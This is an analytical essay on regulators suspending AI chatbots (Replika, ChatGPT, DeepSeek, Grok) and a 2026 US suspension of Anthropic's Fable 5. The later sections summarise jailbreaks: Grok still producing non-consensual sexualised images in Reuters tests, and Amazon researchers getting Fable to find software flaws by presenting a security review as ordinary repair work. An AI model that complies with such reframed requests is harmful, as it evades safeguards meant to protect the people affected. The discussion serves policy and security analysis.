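In *Responsive regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed the best-known answer to the problem of sanctions that are too severe to use. They arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it does. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

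In this scheme, suspension works mostly as a threat. If a regulator's only serious penalty is to close a company down, it will find that politically impossible except against the most outrageous offenders, and companies know this. If it also has several milder penalties, it can punish small offences lightly, and by the time it suspends a firm, the firm will have ignored so many warnings that few people will object. The prospect of suspension makes the early conversations between regulator and firm more productive.

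The pyramid keeps *r* small for a firm that comes forward and *S* + *C* large for one that hides or resists, as the reporting condition requires. It also preserves marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit the lesser of two offences. If every fault led to an 18-day suspension, a firm that already had one hidden fault would lose little by adding a worse one.

The pyramid fits less well with Kaplow and Shavell on the first offence. They wanted a company that reports to face the same penalty it could expect, on average, if it stayed silent. A regulator that answers the first report with friendly advice imposes almost no penalty, so companies will report gladly but have little reason to prevent that first incident. The conflict is smaller if the first report moves the company up a step, so that its next fault draws a harsher response. A far-sighted company will take that into account before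 the first incident, but one racing to release a new model may not.

The greater difficulty is catastrophic risk. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) notes that where the potential harm is disastrous, a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels of the pyramid instead of climbing it step by step. A warning letter would not be enough for a model that gives workable instructions for a biological weapon. But an immediate suspension can be purely corrective. If the authority restores the model promptly after the repair and adds no penalty for a company that reported, *r* may still be far below *S*, especially since a company that cooperates can usually finish the repair sooner.

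### When the firm is not one person

The reporting condition assumes that the firm is a single rational agent that knows the chance of detection and the size of every penalty, and no real company fits that description.

Companies have to guess both the chance of discovery and *r*. In the version where reporting costs $60 million and concealment costs $600 million if discovered, managers who believe that the chance of discovery is 5 percent will hide the fault, since they expect to lose only $30 million. If the true chance is 20 percent, hiding it costs $120 million on average, so the penalties were strong enough to make reporting the better choice, but the managers misjudged the risk. An authority can correct such errors cheaply by publicising how it discovered past cases. Uncertainty about *r* also discourages reporting, because a discount that depends on an official's discretion is worth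 less to a nervous company than one written into law, such as a safe harbour.

The assumption of a single agent is the more misleading of the two. Suppose that the head of the picture team discovers the fault in Wren and expects to be dismissed if it becomes known, a personal loss of $500,000. Reporting the fault to the company's board makes that loss certain, while saying nothing leaves a 10 percent chance of it. The company as a whole might gladly pay $60 million to avoid the risk of losing $600 million, but the board can't make that choice if it doesn't know about the fault. Larger penalties on the company may make things worse, because the board would be angrier at whoever brings the news. Researchers have studied how strongly fear of punishment affects reporting by individuals, particularly in hospitals and aviation.

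Coffee (1980), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, called fines an inefficient way to deter organisations and urged the authorities to concentrate on the individual who made the decision. The 1981 article argued for punishing both the individual and the firm. A company that escapes punishment can profit from the pressure it put on its staff, and the head of the picture team has the same reasons to keep quiet if only the company is punished. If authorities do punish individuals, any reduction in penalties for reporting must also apply to them, or the people who know about a fault will have even more reason to hide it.

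Angelucci and Han examined how penalties should be reduced for reporting misconduct when employees and their employer want different things. They found that lighter sanctions for employees who report increase deterrence, and that the employer should get only a partial reduction. They pointed out that the law tends to do the reverse. Leniency schemes for companies that report are common and often also protect the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report are rare.

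Employees who can safely report also change the company's calculation by raising *p*. If each person who knows of a fault has a 1 percent chance of telling the authority, independently of the others, a secret shared by ten people has about a 10 percent chance of getting out, and one shared by 50 about a 40 percent chance. At 40 percent, the concealment penalty needed to make Wren's maker report, even if it must serve the full 18 days, falls from $3.24 billion to $540 million, comfortably within the EU's ceiling. Real colleagues do not act independently, and a company may respond by telling fewer of them about a fault. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, drew a compatible conclusion from research in psychology. They regard corporate liability as vital, partly because it expresses society's condemnation and so shapes what employees think is acceptable. But they found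 that neither condemnation nor formal sanctions can deter misconduct unless governments detect it reliably.

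## Did chatbots become safer after regulators suspended them?

Between February 2023 and January 2026, authorities in five countries took seven measures that made a chatbot wholly or partly unavailable. Italy acted against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, South Korea had new downloads of DeepSeek halted, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok. Most of the companies made changes within weeks or months, usually by rewriting privacy notices, adding opt-out forms or asking users for their age. The most informative tests of the new safeguards, on Replika and Grok, found them easy to get past. Most of the faults were already public when the regulators stepped in, so these cases are better evidence of how companies fix known faults than of whether they would report hidden ones.

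### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

Replika, made by the US company Luka, is a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a companion, a therapist or a romantic partner. In early 2023 journalists tested it and reported that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, then examined the app. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and nothing blocked users who said they were under age. The Garante used its GDPR power to stop Luka processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka closed the app and website there.

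Luka asked twice for the order to be lifted. In June 2023 the Garante agreed, on six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy before they registered, put an age gate on every sign-up page, stop a rejected child from immediately trying again with another birth date, and give users an easy way to exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag unsuitable replies. On 14 July Luka wrote that it had done all this, but it still described the reopening as a future event, so the suspension lasted at least 162 days.

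The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), issued nearly two years after the regulator agreed to let Replika return, reports the regulator's own tests of the app. A child the age gate had blocked could open a private browser window, enter a different email address and register without waiting the required 24 hours. A child who had lied about their birth date could later enter the true one in the profile settings and keep the account. When a user said plainly that they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm that they were over 18. Users could flag unsuitable replies, but the Garante could not tell what Luka did with the flags.

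No other case offers such a direct comparison, because here one authority examined the same safeguard before and after a suspension. Replika had no age check before the order. Afterwards it had one that stopped children who were honest about their age or gave up easily. This was an improvement, and the Garante found that Luka made it only after the order, but the regulator did not measure how many children the check kept out. According to its press release *AI* (2025), the Garante fined Luka €5 million, and Luka's appeal was still pending in May 2025. The fine was for infringements dating from the day of the original order. The Garante responded to the weak new age check with another order, which gave Luka 30 days to fix it.

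The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI fixed the bug, but on 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order. It cited the breach and wider doubts about training data, transparency and age checks, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). OpenAI then cut off access from Italy.

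The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists what OpenAI had to do by 30 April to reopen ChatGPT. It had to explain how it used personal data, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data for training. It also had to correct false statements about people, or delete them where correction was technically impossible. Two harder tasks could wait until after the reopening. OpenAI had until 15 May to start a public information campaign and until 30 September to introduce age verification that went beyond asking for a birth date.

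ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*), 29 days after the Garante issued its order and only 17 days after it set its terms. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the changes OpenAI described, including a longer privacy policy, a way to have inaccurate information erased and a form for opting out of training. OpenAI offered the form to all European users, so the order also benefited people outside Italy. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante cited a note in which OpenAI described its own measures as evidence of compliance.

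These changes gave people more control over their data. They did little to change what ChatGPT would say to a user, and they did not address the bug, which OpenAI had already fixed. They also did not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data. The Garante told the company to name a different legal basis and reserved judgment on whether that basis was valid.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* gives the main grounds as a lack of transparency and training without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also found that OpenAI had never notified it of the March 2023 breach and had not carried out the information campaign. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision without considering any of these findings. The court held that only Ireland could decide the case after February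 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base.

Of all these cases, the penalty for OpenAI's unreported breach came closest to punishing concealment. It was a weak example even before it was annulled, because users had seen the leaked titles on their own screens and OpenAI could hardly have kept the breach secret. But a developer deciding whether to notify a regulator next time could reasonably conclude that the suspension came quickly regardless, while the penalty for failing to notify came 19 months later and was overturned.

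### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea, 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what data its chatbot collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory". It had found that the website still worked in Italy, and on 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* (Romano) describes the restriction as definitive, whereas the ChatGPT order was temporary. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the DeepSeek ban was still in force a year later.

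DeepSeek cooperated much more with South Korea in the same weeks. The country's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recommended a halt to downloads and DeepSeek agreed, according to Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025). The halt began on 15 February. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* explains that it applied only to new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep using it and anyone could use the website. The commission merely advised users not to type in personal information.

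Officials then inspected the service and found that DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. DeepSeek said it used the platform to improve security and the user interface. The commission replied that this did not require users' prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them while downloads were suspended. DeepSeek also translated its privacy policy into Korean, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* quotes an official as saying that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily and could decide when to resume them.

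DeepSeek resumed app downloads in Korea on 28 April, after 72 days and only five days after the commission adopted its findings. The commission had told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent to Volcano, but an official said that it had "not yet been verified" whether this had happened, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission planned at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

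DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean regulator but not the Italian one. To explain the difference, Christakis and Raj point to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement, which made its threats credible, and to the company's commercial interest in the Korean market. The terms may also have mattered. Korea left existing users alone and let DeepSeek choose its return date, so the company had little to lose by cooperating, whereas Italy imposed a full ban. The ban did not cause DeepSeek's refusal to cooperate, however, because the company had denied that EU law applied before the Garante banned anything. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

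The DeepSeek case also suggests that suspending chatbots may not deter other developers. In 2023 the Garante suspended two chatbots partly because they had no age checks and did not properly explain how they used data. Less than two years later, DeepSeek launched with both faults. Christakis and Raj find this remarkable because the ChatGPT case had clearly shown developers what European regulators expected. But a company that considers the Italian market optional has little reason to fear losing it. DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, even though its share of Western markets stayed low.

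### Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available within his social network X. Around the start of 2026, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, described a large number of complaints and quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted from Grok's account. At the peak, users were successfully making thousands of these requests an hour in public posts, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

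Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Malaysia's communications regulator had first written to X and xAI to demand stronger safeguards, but in their replies the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images after the fact (Michigan Public, *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes*, 2026). None of the three countries needed a new AI law. Sagun Trajano argues in *Grok* (2026) that they could act fast because they had statutes and technical routines from years of blocking pornography and gambling sites.

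The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia let Grok back quickly, with little public evidence that it had become safer. The Philippine block lasted five days. A cybercrime official said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was "satisfied", according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, following a meeting with company representatives, and cited additional safety measures without naming them. Indonesia waited 22 days, then accepted a written commitment from X. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) quotes an Indonesian official who called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

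Two days after Indonesia's decision, Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), which describes a test run after X announced curbs on Grok's public output. Nine reporters asked the chatbot for sexualised images of people and in some cases told it that the subjects had not consented. Reuters found that Grok continued to make such images. It complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, while chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

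The success rate thus fell from 82 to 67 percent. Even if the two sets of prompts were equally hard, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is poor evidence of progress. Both rounds also came after X's announcement, so neither can serve as a baseline from before the curbs. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) described a think tank's analysis from mid-January, in which most of the Grok content still showed nudity or sexual activity.

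Grok's public account on X did stop producing "the same flood" of sexualised pictures, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. This matters to the people in the photographs because a picture posted under their own name for thousands to see does more damage than one a stranger makes in private. But anyone who made an image in a private chat could still post it elsewhere.

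The table compares the seven measures. "None known" means that no test or fine had come to public notice.

| Measure | Trigger | Legal basis | Time offline | Condition for return | What the company changed | Outside test of the change | Later fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | Journalists' tests; no age check | GDPR | At least 162 days | Age gate, privacy policy, plans to keep out minors | Age gate, 24-hour wait, flagging of replies | Garante, 2025: age check easy to evade | €5 million; appeal pending in May 2025 |
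| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data breach; doubts about training data and age checks | GDPR | 29 days | Privacy notices, right to object, age question | Notices, opt-out form, erasure tool | None known before return; Garante later found no information campaign | €15 million; annulled in 2026 for lack of jurisdiction |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Unsatisfactory reply to the regulator | GDPR | Still banned after a year | None built in | Left Italian app stores before the order; later named an EU representative | None known | None known |
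| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Concerns about data handling | Data-protection law; formally voluntary | 72 days, new downloads only | Company's own decision, after recommendations | Korean privacy policy, opt-out, age check, no more prompts sent to Volcano | Follow-up checks planned; deletion unverified at return | None known |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Existing law on online content | 22 days | Written commitment | Curbs on public images | Reuters: most prompts still worked | None known |
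| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Same, after unsatisfactory replies to notices | Existing law on online content | Nearly two weeks | Confirmation of unnamed safety measures | Curbs on public images | Reuters, as above | None known |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | Same | Existing cybercrime law | 5 days | Officials' check of safeguards | Curbs on public images | Officials "satisfied"; Reuters found otherwise | None known |

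### Getting round a national block

Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* calls software difficult to ban for this reason. Some of the few measurements of how users respond come from Italy's ChatGPT block.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky treated the ban as a natural experiment. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Google searches and traffic data showed a marked rise in the use of tools for evading blocks. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found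 a way round the ban but lost working time while looking for it.

The fall in output is less certain than the rise in evasion. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed results. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. This doesn't cast doubt on the rise in evasion, but programmers and people who search for VPNs are not typical users, and many others presumably went without ChatGPT for a month.

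Evasion matters more when an order is meant to protect people other than the product's users. An Italian who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT gave up the order's protection but harmed nobody else. Grok's victims, however, were mostly not its users. Indonesia's block could not stop people abroad, or Indonesians with a VPN, from using Grok to digitally undress an Indonesian woman in a photograph. Sagun Trajano adds that separate national bans may push such images onto less regulated services. A national block therefore protects people mainly by forcing the company to fix the product everywhere.

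### How much of the change came from the suspensions?

The Italian cases of 2023 show the clearest link between a regulator's order and fixes to a chatbot. The Garante listed its demands, and within weeks OpenAI announced measures that met most of them. In the Replika case, the Garante found that the chatbot had no age check before the order.

The link between suspension and safety is much weaker for Grok. X had already restricted image-making to paying users before the first country blocked the service. By 12 January, Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue and a court order blocking X (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The British government was also preparing to make "nudification" apps a crime, the EU, France and India were asking questions,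 and newspapers were covering the story daily. Any of these pressures could have led to the mid-January curbs. The case for crediting the Southeast Asian blocks would be stronger if X had made a change only for those countries, or just after a block and before any other pressure. Malaysia did not name the measures it accepted, so outsiders cannot check for such a change.

The blocks at least got the company's attention. When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, xAI sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". The company had answered Malaysia's letters vaguely before the block, but ten days after the block began, its representatives were discussing safeguards and Malaysian law with the regulator. If a company like X could easily absorb or ignore a country's fines, a block may be the only sanction that gets the company to engage with the regulator.

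Speed is the other strong argument for suspension orders. OpenAI changed its service in 29 days under the suspension. The fine for the same conduct took a further year and a half, and OpenAI ultimately paid nothing. Economists who prefer fines to closures generally assume that an authority can collect the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is too harsh if the suspension counts as enforcement, because the opt-out forms lasted longer than the fine.

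But regulators verified less in order to move quickly. A regulator that has cut off a popular service is under pressure to restore it, and the quickest way is to accept the company's description of its own repairs, as Italy did with ChatGPT and Indonesia did with Grok. The company then has a strong incentive to make whichever changes it can finish soonest. An age gate takes days to build, whereas an image model that reliably refuses to undress people may take months. A regulator could avoid this by publishing the test that the product must pass before it returns. In Replika's case, trying to register twice from a private browser window would have revealed one of the main weaknesses in a few minutes.

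### Who found the faults

Journalists exposed Replika's lack of safeguards, and its users had complained in reviews. ChatGPT's users saw the leaked conversation titles, and victims of Grok's image editing could find the altered pictures on X. No suspension in these cases resulted from a company's own report to the regulator. Detection was almost certain, so the companies' behaviour is weak evidence of what a developer would do about a fault that only its own engineers had seen.

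DeepSeek's transfers to Volcano are the closest example to a hidden fault. An ordinary user could not have noticed them, and only a government inspection established what the app was sending. The inspection began because of general worries about DeepSeek, many of which came from the company's own privacy policy. The policy said that DeepSeek stored data in China and listed the rhythm of users' typing among the data it collected. When the Korean commission asked about the typing data, DeepSeek replied that it had never collected any and had drafted the list before deciding what it needed. It then removed the item. The change may simply have made the policy accurate, but a less scrupulous company could conclude that it would avoid scrutiny by disclosing less.

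## What did the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show?

In June 2026 the US government took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models made by the US company Anthropic, offline over a fault reported by another company, Amazon. Few people had seen the fault, unlike those in Replika and Grok. Fable 5 returned after 18 days with a filter that blocks the reported technique, and Anthropic promised to tell the government more in future. The safety gain looks small, because other models could already do what the technique got Fable to do. The effect on reporting is harder to judge. The worldwide shutdown over a disputed finding gives developers a reason to keep such findings to themselves, but no public data show whether any have done so.

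### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a scheme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the classifiers "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model.

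Anthropic told officials about Fable's launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government and Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

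On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Anthropic says that at 1 pm they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump approved the restrictions. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

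Two weeks later the department let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The letter did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

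Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a French engineer in Chicago needed a licence as much as one in Paris, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Techzine pointed out that identity checks would have allowed a service for Americans only, and that Anthropic was either unable or unwilling to run them. Anthropic could hardly have checked hundreds of millions of users in one evening, but checking its large business customers over the following two weeks seems more feasible.

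The department relied on two legal powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that takes effect at once.

Lawyers doubted that these powers stretch so far. A person who types a question into Fable never receives the model's weights, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department's export-control bureau had not treated remote use of software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called treating it as one "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, especially for the weights, but noted that the House had passed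 a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Export control gives developers much less protection than the EU's AI Act, which gives them a right to stated grounds and a hearing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The threat of prosecution also deters defiance much more than the EU's financial penalties do.

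Few critics objected to the government having the power to stop a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the June order, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary, calls the order about as stupid as possible, but also says the White House needs to be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline in some circumstances.

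### Did Anthropic refuse to repair the fault?

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version the day after the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic had patched the fault. He described this as his understanding from talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is second-hand. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios much the same and complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

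Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It had examined a report that it believed had led to the order and thought the finding minor. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

That warning rests on the claim that every model has narrow jailbreaks, and the evidence for it is good. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable within hours, at first for single exchanges. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, says that 11 techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable within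 hours of its release. 0DIN sells security services, so it has an interest in a high count, and the count does not measure how much harm the techniques could do. Still, it suggests that very few models would stay on sale if any jailbreak justified a shutdown.

In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and it declined. The accounts differ mainly on whether the company had a fair chance to repair the fault instead. It could not have done so in 90 minutes, since the repair that eventually satisfied the government came during two weeks of joint work. However, Anthropic seems to have had Amazon's report before the order, because it had already sent a copy to an outside reviewer. Kahn (2026) noted in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted the company. Sacks's complaint has some force if Anthropic had known for several days, but if it had only just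 heard, the government went from a first request to a total shutdown in less than a day.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on 18 June. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back. The last question matters because a developer can do little to shorten a corrective suspension without knowing what would end it.

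### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers gave several models open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it corrected the code when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the corrections, which took several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw to correct it, so an attacker might use the same approach to learn where a program is weak.

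This description comes from Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She created the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay outsiders to report flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because defenders find, fix and test every day. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

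Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail it had left out of its 12 June statement. The company then gave the same task to eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same demonstration, and many could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a large stake in the result, but others had access to the models it named and could repeat the comparison.

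Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, and Kahn counted about 100 the next day, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Zoom. The letter said that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos added that Fable could show how a single flaw might be exploited, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully automated attacks.

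The letter is better evidence about rival models than about Amazon's report, which Moussouris said the other signatories had not read. She believed she was the only outside expert who had. The public therefore has to rely on the judgment of one reader, whom Anthropic chose, although she does not speak for the company and also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

Sacks answered that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He would be right if the bypass had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, but neither his account nor Lutnick's letter included evidence that it had.

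Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department shut down a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly. However, strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it.

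The government may have had another reason for the suspension. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. If so, the public argument over the jailbreak's severity addressed only part of the government's reasoning.

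Politics may also have influenced the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the new order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner asked whether something other than "objective national security concerns" was behind it. This doubt weakens deterrence, because other developers cannot tell how much safer they would have to be to avoid the same treatment.

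### What changed when Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, but gives no figure for the increase. The 99 percent figure applies only to this technique and does not measure how well Fable would resist others, such as those in 0DIN's catalogue.

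When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so an attacker who wants that kind of help has lost very little. Defenders find the model somewhat less convenient, as Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defence, and that seems to have happened, although nobody has measured by how much.

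Anthropic's other models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi all stayed available during the 18-day shutdown, so Anthropic's test results suggest that it removed almost none of the ability that Amazon had reported. If officials really feared that foreign groups were reaching Mythos itself, the shutdown may have allowed time for something more important than a new filter.

Anthropic's promises to the government may outlast the classifier. The company will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and let them test its fixes. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of these promises put existing practice in writing, since the government had already tested Fable before release.

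In a letter of 30 June, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Those commitments include telling the government about malicious activity, so Anthropic could now lose its models for failing to report it. But a serious jailbreak that Anthropic did report might count as a change of circumstances, and the quoted terms do not protect a company that reports one.

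Other developers also became more deferential to the government, and perhaps more careful. On 26 June OpenAI said that it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share models before release. The threat may well have encouraged cooperation, but a presidential order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models this way, and OpenAI might have cooperated anyway. Moussouris expects every US developer to block too much to avoid being singled out.

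### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and the last column of the table applies them to Amazon's technique as far as public accounts allow.

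| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts | Zero on Anthropic's tests; higher if officials were right |
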